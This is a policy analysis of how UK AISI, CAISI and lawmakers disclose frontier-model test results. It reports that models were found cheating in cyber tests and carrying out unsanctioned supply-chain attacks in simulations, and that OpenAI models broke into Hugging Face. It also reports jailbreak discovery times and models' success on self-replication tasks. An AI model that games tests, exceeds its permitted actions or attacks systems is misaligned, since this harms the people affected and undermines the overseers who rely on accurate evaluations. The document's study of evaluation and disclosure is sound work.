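The best success rate on hacking tasks suited to an apprentice rose from under 9 per cent in late 2023 to 50 per cent. The best rate on 11 simplified tasks that a model would need to master to copy itself to other computers, such as buying computing power, rose from under 5 per cent in early 2023 to over 60 per cent by the summer of 2025. UK AISI's experts took 10 minutes to find a jailbreak for "Model A" that worked across a range of requests for help with biological misuse. They took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, to find one for "Model B", which was released six months later.

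Pooling results lets an agency publish on subjects it would hesitate to discuss with a company's name attached. UK AISI withheld its biology findings from the 2024 joint report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A year later it reported that the best models scored about 60 per cent higher than PhD-level experts on its biology questions, which implies a score of about 61 per cent against the experts' average of 38 per cent. Someone looking for help with a biological weapon learns from this that frontier models are good at biology, but not which one is best.

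Pooled data can also reveal patterns that a ranking can't. UK AISI compared models' scores on a standard science test with their resistance to attacks in a public competition. Differences in capability accounted for less than 10 per cent of the variation in resistance. Buyers would therefore often be wrong to assume that the most capable model is also the most resistant to attack.

The drawback is that averages hide careless companies, and charts that show only the leader leave them out. UK AISI found that basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent systems, while others withstood specialists for many hours. It attributed the difference mostly to how much effort and money each company had put into its defences. Officials therefore know which companies have neglected their safeguards, but the public doesn't. The UK government's press release for the launch, *Inaugural report pioneered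 by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, says only that protection "still varies across companies".

Even when results are pooled, a reader who knows when each company released its models can often guess which one raised the best score. UK AISI also named OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies whose new defences came before safeguards improved, which narrows the possible developers of Model B.

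Trend reports go out of date quickly, too. In its first trends report, in December 2025, UK AISI wrote that models still struggled with realistic multi-stage attacks. Four months later it published a report on a model that had completed one from start to finish. UK AISI had planned regular editions of the trends report, but the posts listed on its website up to 26 October 2026 do not include a second one.

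### Named reports on one model at a time

The model was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. UK AISI published its results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview finished all 32 steps of "The Last Ones", the simulated attack on a company network, in 3 of its 10 attempts, and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview also solved 73 per cent of the institute's expert-level hacking puzzles. No model could solve any of them before April 2025.

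In May UK AISI returned to the subject in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which gave results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a newer version of Mythos Preview. It also gave results for "Cooling Tower", a second simulated attack on the kind of systems that run industrial equipment. UK AISI didn't present a league table, but anyone can make one from the two reports.

| Model | Complete runs of "The Last Ones" | Complete runs of "Cooling Tower" |
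|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | None reported |
| Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | None reported |

Journalists did this within days. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, told readers of the Pakistani broadcaster ARY News that the newer Mythos had "outperformed" GPT-5.5. The results on "The Last Ones" alone are weak evidence for that. If the two models were equally good and succeeded nine times in 20 attempts between them, chance would split those successes six to three, or more unevenly, about 37 per cent of the time. The three complete runs of "Cooling Tower" strengthen the case for Mythos.

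UK AISI's shorter tasks hardly separated the two models. Both solved nearly all of the six longest ones, even under a tight limit on tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. GPT-5.5 fell short on one of the six, but solved it on every attempt when the testers lifted the limit. The models' order on those tasks therefore depended on the token limit, which the testers had set to keep results comparable over time. In July the institute reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability tests, which further complicates the comparison.

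Other outsiders compared the models more carefully. Sceptics had accused Anthropic of exaggerating Mythos Preview's hacking abilities, partly because GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of hacking benchmarks. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, brought together the public evidence in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*. When an agency declines to rank models, outsiders do so with less information than the agency has.

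These reports disclose much more than the UK AI Safety Institute's 2024 policy suggested, which was that it would keep its methods confidential and publish a selection of results. In 2026 it disclosed the number of steps in each attack, the number of attempts, the token limit and its estimate of how long a human would need, and it referred readers to a paper describing both simulations. These details make the results much easier to interpret.

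It is still unclear how results are selected for publication, because the policy gives grounds for withholding a result but no rule for choosing which of the rest to publish. NIST posts every face recognition result, so a missing vendor either has not entered or has failed a technical check. But if UK AISI publishes nothing on a model, readers can't tell whether it found nothing interesting, found something too alarming to publish or never tested the model.

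Selective reporting also increases the advertising effect, because a model that breaks a record is the obvious one to write about. UK AISI called Mythos Preview "a step up over previous frontier models", a government statement that would be very useful in sales. But in the same report, UK AISI said the simulated networks had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so it could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target.

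Testers can name a company without ranking it against its competitors by comparing its model with its own earlier ones. According to AISI's summary of a report from 28 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models did. A supply-chain attack reaches its target by tampering with software that the target relies on. The public can see that this behavior got worse, and OpenAI can't use the result as evidence that it beats Anthropic. But a buyer choosing between the two companies still learns rather little.

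### Publication after repair

On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of their work with CAISI and UK AISI. According to MLex's *OpenAI and Anthropic vulnerabilities found by US, UK safety institutes* (2025), both companies reported weaknesses that the institutes had found, some before release and some afterwards.

The institutes had seen much more than an ordinary customer can. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving them access at various stages of a model's development. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that the testers also looked for ways around early safeguards, and that Anthropic changed its defences in response. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) presents its cooperation as voluntary as well.

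The governments said very little themselves about the weaknesses UK AISI and CAISI had found, so the public read the companies' accounts instead. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* is a few paragraphs long and refers readers to the companies' posts for the findings. Two weeks later, NIST also pointed to the posts for the "concrete security improvements" that had followed CAISI's work.

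This form has several advantages. It names the companies, shows readers that testing led to changes, and gives attackers little help if the repairs hold. Any advertising concerns the company's diligence, which is much healthier to compete on than hacking ability.

When software security researchers privately warn a manufacturer about a flaw, they usually set a deadline for publishing it. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the manufacturer 90 days and then publishes the flaw even if it has not been fixed. A public catalogue gives each flaw a number and names the affected product. The deadline matters most, because it stops the manufacturer from keeping the finding secret by doing nothing.

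Neither government has disclosed a deadline of this kind in its agreements with AI developers. A developer can take credit for repairing a weakness but may never have to mention a warning it ignored. The two accounts from September 2025 come from companies that acted and were willing to say so, so they are poor evidence of how often companies act on what testers tell them.

The custom would need changes before it suited AI. UK AISI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre discussed this that same month in a post called "From bugs to bypasses". An ordinary software flaw usually sits in a particular piece of code, which the manufacturer can rewrite. A jailbreak exploits the way a model responds to language, so a filter that blocks one wording may miss another. By the end of 2025, UK AISI had found jailbreaks that worked across many kinds of request in every system it had tested, so an agency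 that waited until a model had no weaknesses left would never publish anything.

A government testing body could publish a short record of each finding after a fixed period. An invented entry might read: "Company X. Reported 3 March, repaired 20 March. An expert team needed nine hours to find the weakness, and 14 hours to find another after the repair." Readers would learn how quickly the company responded and whether the model became harder to break, without the record revealing the method to attackers.

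### Results in the developer's own document

An agency can also leave publication to the developer's system card. Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview is very long, and the "External testing" section in its chapter on how well the model works on its own takes up about two pages (44 to 46).

The developer usually decides whether to mention an outside result, how much of it to quote and what to print beside it. It can do this fairly, and a company that misrepresented a government test would risk a dispute with the government. Still, a card can be accurate in every sentence and give a flattering picture overall. For example, "testers found several weaknesses, which we have addressed" could describe trivial problems or very serious ones.

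Readers can check the developer's version only when the tester also publishes its own, as UK AISI did for Mythos Preview. They can't do this for the American models CAISI has tested since 2024, because CAISI hasn't published a full report on any of them.

The tester and the developer could share control over publication more evenly. The tester might write a summary that the developer has to print unchanged, or keep the right to publish its own account if they can't agree on the wording. Neither government has published its terms for developers who quote its results, so outsiders don't know whether either arrangement already exists.

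UK AISI could also publish its test plans after a model launches, with the sensitive tasks removed. It said in 2024 that it plans each test before it receives the model, including the methods, a draft of the report and the sort of headline claim it expects to make. Readers could then see which of the planned results were missing from the system card.

The developer may not know everything about AISI's tests either. AISI wants its evaluations to stay out of companies' records, and it tries to share enough for them to trust and act on a result without revealing its full method. In October 2024 it was still working out how to tell developers about findings that might relate to national security. A gap in a system card could therefore mean that the company left something out or that AISI didn't tell the company about it.

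### A ranking that only the industry sees

After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, American electricity companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO sends teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, to inspect each plant roughly every two years and rate it from 1 (best) to 5. INPO shares the rating with the company that runs the plant but not with the public.

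The ratings are not entirely private, because the industry's chief executives see each other's results by name at an annual meeting. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), his book on INPO, the political scientist Joseph Rees describes how the best performers receive congratulations at these meetings, while the executives with the worst plants have to sit through a discussion of their problems. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer that the companies own jointly, also takes the ratings into account when it sets premiums.

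Under this system, American reactors went from producing less than 60 per cent of their potential output in 1980 to nearly 90 per cent in 2000. But the government also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and owners had strong financial reasons to keep their plants running, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from embarrassment among peers.

One case shows the limits of such pressure. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government regulator, shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. According to Rees, INPO had complained about the plant's management for years with little effect. After the shutdown it wrote a scathing letter to the company's board, and the senior executives soon left. INPO's criticism seems to have worked only after the regulator used its power to close the plant, and CAISI and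 UK AISI have no such power behind them.

The conditions that made executives willing to share their ratings are also less common in AI. Most electricity companies at the time had a regional monopoly, so a rival who learned that a plant was badly run couldn't take its customers. An accident at one plant also threatened all the others, which is what Rees's title refers to. AI developers may partly share that fear, since a disaster with one company's model could bring restrictions on them all, but they compete fiercely for the same customers. A private ranking of dangerous capabilities would tell each of them how strong its rivals' unreleased models were, and might well speed up the race between them.

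A closed ranking of safeguards makes much more sense. A chief executive who learned that her company's model was the easiest to abuse would have a reason to act, and her rivals would gain little they could use. Insurers that cover losses from AI could also see the ranking and set their premiums accordingly. So could hospitals or banks that are choosing a model, which would bring back some pressure from buyers. But each new member makes a leak more likely, and a leaked ranking would reach the public without the warnings in a published report.

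### What testing institutes could tell each other

In 2024, several countries set up a closed international network of government testing institutes. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, considers what the network's two leading members might share with the others. She would first ask whether the information includes anything proprietary, and then whether it could help someone advance or misuse AI if it leaked. If both answers are no, the institutes should share it. If either is clearly yes, they should withhold it or perhaps share it with a single trusted ally. If the answer is unclear, they should decide case by case.

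| Thurnherr's category | What she places in it |
|---|---|
| Share by default ("No Brainers") | Lessons about running an institute, standards for tests and for managing risk, testing software, definitions of an AI incident |
| Decide case by case ("Gray Area") | Test results once the model is on the market, detailed test methods, early research, forecasts of risks and capabilities |
| Withhold by default ("High Trust") | Test results before the model is released, access to unreleased models, companies' secrets, reports of cyber incidents at AI companies |

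The same result can move from one category to another when a model is released. A hacking score for an unreleased model could help a competitor or a foreign government, so Thurnherr would withhold it. Once anyone can try the model, the main remaining objection to publishing the score is that the developer might resent the disclosure and cooperate less. She thinks that objection would weaken if institutes gained the power to compel companies to share information.

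The proposal covers sharing between governments, so it can't settle what the public should see. It does imply that anything too sensitive to share with an allied government's testers is too sensitive to publish on a website. UK AISI already discloses more post-release results than the proposal requires. It has published several on its blog with the company's name, whereas Thurnherr would decide case by case whether to share them even with other institutes.

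### How the forms compare

The scores below are judgements based on these cases. Higher scores are better for accountability and cooperation, and lower scores are better for hazard and advertising. An agency can also combine forms, such as by publishing pooled trends for biology and named results for safeguards.

| Form | Accountability | Hazard | Capability advertising | Likely cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
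| Anonymised results | Low. Buyers can't tell who failed, though each developer can see where it stands. | Low. Attackers don't learn which model to choose, unless someone unmasks it. | Low. Nobody can publicly claim the best score. | High. There is little public embarrassment to fear. |
| Pooled trends | Very low. Careless companies disappear among the rest. | Low, even for subjects such as biology. | Low for any one company, though the industry as a whole looks powerful. | High. Companies risk almost nothing. |
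| Named report on one model | High for that company, but patchy, because the agency chooses which models to report on. | Medium. Attackers learn which model is strong. | High, especially when the model breaks a record. | Medium. Developers have mostly kept cooperating with UK AISI, but no one has tried a permanent public ranking. |
| Publication after repair | Medium. Readers see named weaknesses, but may never hear of the ones a company ignored. | Low if the repair holds, and higher for open-weight models. | Low. The company advertises its diligence. | High without a deadline, and probably lower with one. |
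| Developer's system card | Low to medium. The company is named, but it usually chooses the results and the wording. | Low to medium. The developer can leave out risky details, or include too many. | Medium to high. The developer can present an alarming result as an achievement. | Very high. The company keeps control. |
| Ranking inside a closed group | Medium inside the group and almost none outside it. | Low for safeguards unless the table leaks. Higher for capabilities, because rivals learn from them. | Low in public, though a capability ranking could spur rivals on. | Medium. AI developers compete more directly than electricity companies did. |

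## What do bills and laws say about who sees the results?

Few legal rules govern what CAISI and UK AISI publish. Bills before Congress would write some of these decisions into law, and several US states and the European Union have already passed rules on what AI developers must disclose. The clauses on publication are usually short, and many leave the choice to a single official or the company.

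### The bill that would put CAISI in law

The main House bills began as a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in June 2026. The draft would have gone to as many as eight committees, so its sponsors split it into 11 bills, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

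The bill about CAISI is H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee approved 29–0 in late June. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the bill would rename the centre the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

Developers would still take part voluntarily. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the text that went to the committee, would let the centre agree on classified or unclassified tests with any capable developer outside "foreign adversary" countries. It would also require the centre to evaluate both American and adversary systems.

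The director "may" make the required evaluations public, "as the Director determines appropriate". This permission covers only the required evaluations, and the voluntary agreements come under a separate clause, so a developer could argue that the director has no express power to publish a test done under one. But another clause applies NIST's usual internal review to publications about either kind of evaluation, so the drafters probably expected some results from the agreements to be published.

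The confidentiality clause is stricter. It would exempt anything a company gives the director from freedom-of-information requests, and the centre could publish it only with the company's consent. No federal, state, local or tribal government could use the material to regulate the company's related activities.

The bill doesn't settle whether a test score counts as something the company gave. A director who wanted to publish could argue that the score belongs to the centre, citing court rulings on the existing exemption for business secrets. A developer could reply that the score reveals something about a confidential model. The director would decide first, and a court might decide later.

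The Commerce Secretary would appoint the director, and the text doesn't bar the White House from ordering the director not to publish, as officials reportedly did in June 2026. Congress would get an annual report comparing American and adversary systems, but the report wouldn't have to name models or be public.

Testing every major model on the same tasks also costs money. H.R. 9363 would authorise $20 million a year, twice what Congress set aside for 2026. Obernolte proposed raising this to $100 million but withdrew the amendment.

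The committee approved two smaller bills that could make public information more comparable. The READ AI Models Act would have NIST develop templates that companies could voluntarily use to document models. The AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act would set up a voluntary reporting programme and a national database of AI flaws.

### The FRONTIER Act: companies publish, the government keeps copies

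The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would require companies to publish information, but the government itself would publish very little. Obernolte and Trahan introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has three tiers of duties, and each tier adds to the one before:

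- **Frontier developers** have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. They would publish a report with each new model.
- **Large frontier developers** have also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. They would publish a safety plan and hire an outsider each year to check that they follow it.
- **Very large frontier developers** have had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. They would hire a licensed "independent verification organisation" to judge whether their safety measures are good enough.

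The report on a new model would have to include the results of each assessment of catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. A developer that knowingly misled readers could face a penalty of up to $1 million for each day the violation continued.

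Companies could black out trade secrets and anything that might endanger security or the public, but they would have to explain each redaction and give the Commerce Department the full text. A developer that released a model under confidentiality terms for security reasons could delay its public report until a wider release. A limited release to selected security teams, like the one Anthropic arranged for Mythos, might qualify for this delay.

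The verifiers' reports would probably be the most useful to outsiders. At least every six months, each verifier would describe the weaknesses it found, the repairs it recommended and any limits on its access. It would send the report to the company and to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security at the same time. Within 30 days, the company would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy, which would give the public more regular information than it has had on any American developer.

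Some important information would still stay private. After receiving a report, the company would have 14 days to tell the verifier how it planned to respond, and the verifier would have another seven to judge whether the response was adequate. That judgement would go to Commerce, but the company wouldn't have to publish it or the response. A verifier that changed its mind about an earlier favourable finding would have to warn Commerce and the company within seven days, but the change wouldn't have to be made public until the next regular report. Commerce's copies would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests.

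If a federal or state prosecutor thought a company had blacked out too much of a verifier's report, the Under Secretary would review the redactions. An ordinary reader would have no right to request a review.

The government would have to publish two things that name companies. One is a list of registered large developers, which contains no test results. The other is any final emergency order, with sensitive details removed, that suspends or restricts a model because it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order, which could last up to 45 days, would go to Congress within three days but wouldn't have to be public.

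The bill would not produce a ranking, because each company would report results from its own tests. One might publish a 10 per cent success rate on hard hacking tasks and another 40 per cent on easy ones. The bill requires machine-readable reports, so these figures would be easy to put in one table, but the table would be misleading because the tests differ.

The verifiers wouldn't solve this either, because each would propose its own benchmarks when it applied for a licence, and each developer would choose its verifier. Fathom, a group that supports the bill, praises it for licensing competing verifiers instead of writing one test method into law, because their methods can then improve with the science. That is a good reason to keep a particular test out of the statute, but a weaker reason to avoid a common test, since a single agency can also update its test, as NIST does when it replaces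 its photographs.

The bill lets the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for assessments and a format for publications, which could make the reports more alike. If the bill passed as written, those regulations would mostly determine whether readers could compare companies.

If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, the public might also see nothing from a verifier until January 2029. Commerce would have until about the end of June 2027 to write the licensing rules. If it licensed a verifier able to take on clients that same day, the largest developers would have another year to hire one, and the verifier would then have up to six months to report. Publication could take another 30 days.

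### Bills that would make testing compulsory

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), proposed by Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, would have the Energy Department test advanced models. Developers would have to take part before releasing a model, and hand over its code, training data and weights if the department asked. Violators would pay at least $1 million a day.

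The tests would be "standardized and classified". They might give the government a better basis for a ranking than the tests in any other bill, because every developer would have to take similar ones. But the public would not see the ranking. Each developer would receive a formal report on its own system. Congress would receive an analysis of the results within 360 days and then every year, as part of a plan for permanent oversight.

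The senators also call for classified assessments by independent third parties "to maintain transparency and reliability". "Transparency" here can only mean openness to people with security clearances. The bill has no clause on public release. The Energy Department would decide what to declassify, and Congress could press it to release a summary.

Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote in September 2026 and wrote that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act on AI before its recess.

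A newer bill, the American AI Security Act, would have the NSA do the testing. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it on 10 November. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before release, along with information about their training and safety tests. The agency would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, to look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

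In general, a developer could then release the model only if it had acted on the NSA's recommendations or the government had missed its deadline. The public might therefore guess that a released model had satisfied the NSA when the agency had run out of time.

MeriTalk's account of the bill doesn't mention a duty to publish the findings. The Commerce Department would write the regulations with the NSA and the Defense Department. If the bill has no publication clause, those agencies would decide what outsiders learn. The NSA already keeps its cyber benchmark classified under Trump's June order, and would probably prefer to keep these reviews classified too.

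Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has proposed a more open approach in a six-point framework, released on 7 October without legislative text. According to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), NIST would set standards for frontier models, and government and outside testers would check the models continuously. Developers would have to publicly disclose potential risks and what they were doing about them.

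A common NIST standard and continuous testing could produce comparable scores. But Cantwell asks developers to publish risks and remedies, which they could do without publishing a score or mentioning a competitor. Whoever drafts the bill would have to decide whether the testers' own results become public. Cantwell also co-sponsored S. 3952, a bill by Senator Todd Young (R-Indiana) that would give NIST's AI centre a basis in law.

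### What state laws make public

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety plan. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security. Companies report serious incidents to the state's emergency services office. Individual reports are exempt from public records requests, but the office is to publish anonymised summaries from 2027.

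The state does not test models itself, so readers learn what each company chose to measure, and two companies' reports may have very little in common. The FRONTIER Act would take much the same approach nationally, but it would also require smaller companies that train frontier models to publish results.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. ML Strategies, a government relations firm, describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of frontier models. The public sees an audit's findings only if someone publishes them. Audits also usually check a company against its own commitments, so a company that promises little can do well.

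Federal law could replace all three state frontier laws. The Great American AI Act draft would have pre-empted state laws on AI development for three years, or longer if Congress renewed the ban. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), a law firm's analysis, concluded that this could cover the three frontier laws. Trahan's office preferred the term "federalized" and argued that standards for transparency and auditing belong at the federal level, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

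The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on developers to disclose the results, methods, benchmarks or thresholds of catastrophic-risk tests. The ban has no expiry date. California or New York could not then order companies to take a common test and publish their scores. A state university could presumably still buy access to the models on sale, test them all and publish a ranking, since this would put no new obligation on developers.

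Brad Carson, who runs the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the June draft would turn the current floor on state AI laws into a federal ceiling. The effect on public access to test results would depend on how much the Under Secretary required of companies. A weak federal rule would leave the public with less information than a stricter state law might have provided.

### What the European Union makes public

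The European Union's AI Act divides information between officials and the public much as the American bills do. It places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. These providers must test their models, including by trying to break their defences, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models.

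A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how a company can meet these duties. A company that signs it gives the AI Office a "Model Report" around the time it releases a model in the EU. The report covers the test results, the safeguards and the company's reasons for thinking the remaining risk is acceptable.

Signatories promise the public only a summary, and only if, and as far as, publishing it is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary should describe the results and safeguards at a high level, but companies may leave out sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken their protections. Companies first judge what is necessary, though the AI Office can challenge how they apply the code.

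Article 78 of the Act requires officials to keep confidential the information they obtain "in carrying out their tasks", and specifically protects trade secrets, source code and security interests. This is broader than the clause in H.R. 9363, which covers what a company supplies. If the Commission tested a model itself, as the Act allows, Article 78 could cover its findings to the extent that they revealed something protected.

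The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, but the list doesn't include scores or rankings. The Act doesn't require the Commission to publish the results of its own tests, so it would have to decide case by case what it could release without breaching Article 78.

### The measures compared

The American entries give the latest status reported between September and November 2026.

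| Measure | Who tests | Who receives the findings | What must be public | Are companies named? | Could readers rank the results? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9363 (CAISI) | CAISI | CAISI and other agencies; Congress gets an annual comparison with adversary systems | Nothing; the director may publish | If the director chooses | Yes, if the director publishes scores on a common test | Cleared committee 29–0 in June; no floor vote by mid-September |
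| FRONTIER Act | Developers, with outside auditors and verifiers | Commerce Department and prosecutors | Developers' risk results; redacted audit and verifier reports; final emergency orders | Yes | No, unless Commerce requires common tests | In committee |
| American AI Security Act | NSA | NSA, which sends recommendations to the developer | No duty reported | No duty reported | Officials perhaps; the public no | Introduced 10 November; in committee |
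| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Energy Department | The developer; Congress gets an analysis | Nothing | No | Officials could; the public no | Introduced September 2025; no vote by mid-September 2026 |
| Cantwell's framework | Government and outside testers | Not yet specified | Developers' accounts of risks and remedies | Yes, by publishing their own accounts | Only if a later bill requires scores | Principles only, October 2026 |
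| California and New York laws | Developers | The public; the state receives incident reports | Safety plans in both; risk results in California | Yes | No | California in force; New York from January 2027 |
| EU AI Act and code | Developers; the Commission may also test | AI Office | A summary when necessary; a list of models with systemic risk | Yes | No | In force; the Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026 |

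### Would any of them create a public ranking?

None of these measures would require a table like NIST's for face recognition. The measures that require companies to publish don't set a common test. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would create a common test but classify the results. H.R. 9363 comes closest, because it would let CAISI run a common test and publish named scores, but it wouldn't require CAISI to publish any.

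The sponsors have said little about the choice between public rankings and confidential reporting. In the coverage of these bills, they argue mostly about whether testing should be compulsory, who should do it and whether states may pass their own laws. The coverage quotes nobody who says they considered a ranking and rejected it.

Their closest comments are about companies that report on themselves. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* covers a September letter in which ten representatives, including Obernolte and Trahan, told House leaders that the country could not rely on "self-selected public reporting of incidents of concern". That is an argument for compulsory disclosure and outside checks, both of which the FRONTIER Act provides. But the letter was about incidents such as OpenAI's models breaking into Hugging Face, and requiring companies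 to report incidents doesn't show how their models compare.

Politics may also explain the preference for company reports. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat whose district includes much of Silicon Valley, said at the conference Saxena covered that both the large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure, transparency and third-party auditing. A government ranking of dangerous capabilities would be harder to agree on, because of the security and advertising concerns that distinguish it from a face recognition ranking.

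Any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will have to start again. Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote on a combined bill in December. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* on 1 December that it was still unclear what their AI legislation would look like. Cantwell may well chair the Senate Commerce Committee in January, so her outline could matter more than bills that are now further along.

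CAISI might not need a new law to publish a ranking if developers signed the terms that NIST sets for face recognition vendors. Under H.R. 9363, signing would also give the consent that the confidentiality clause requires. But the White House could forbid the director to ask developers to sign.
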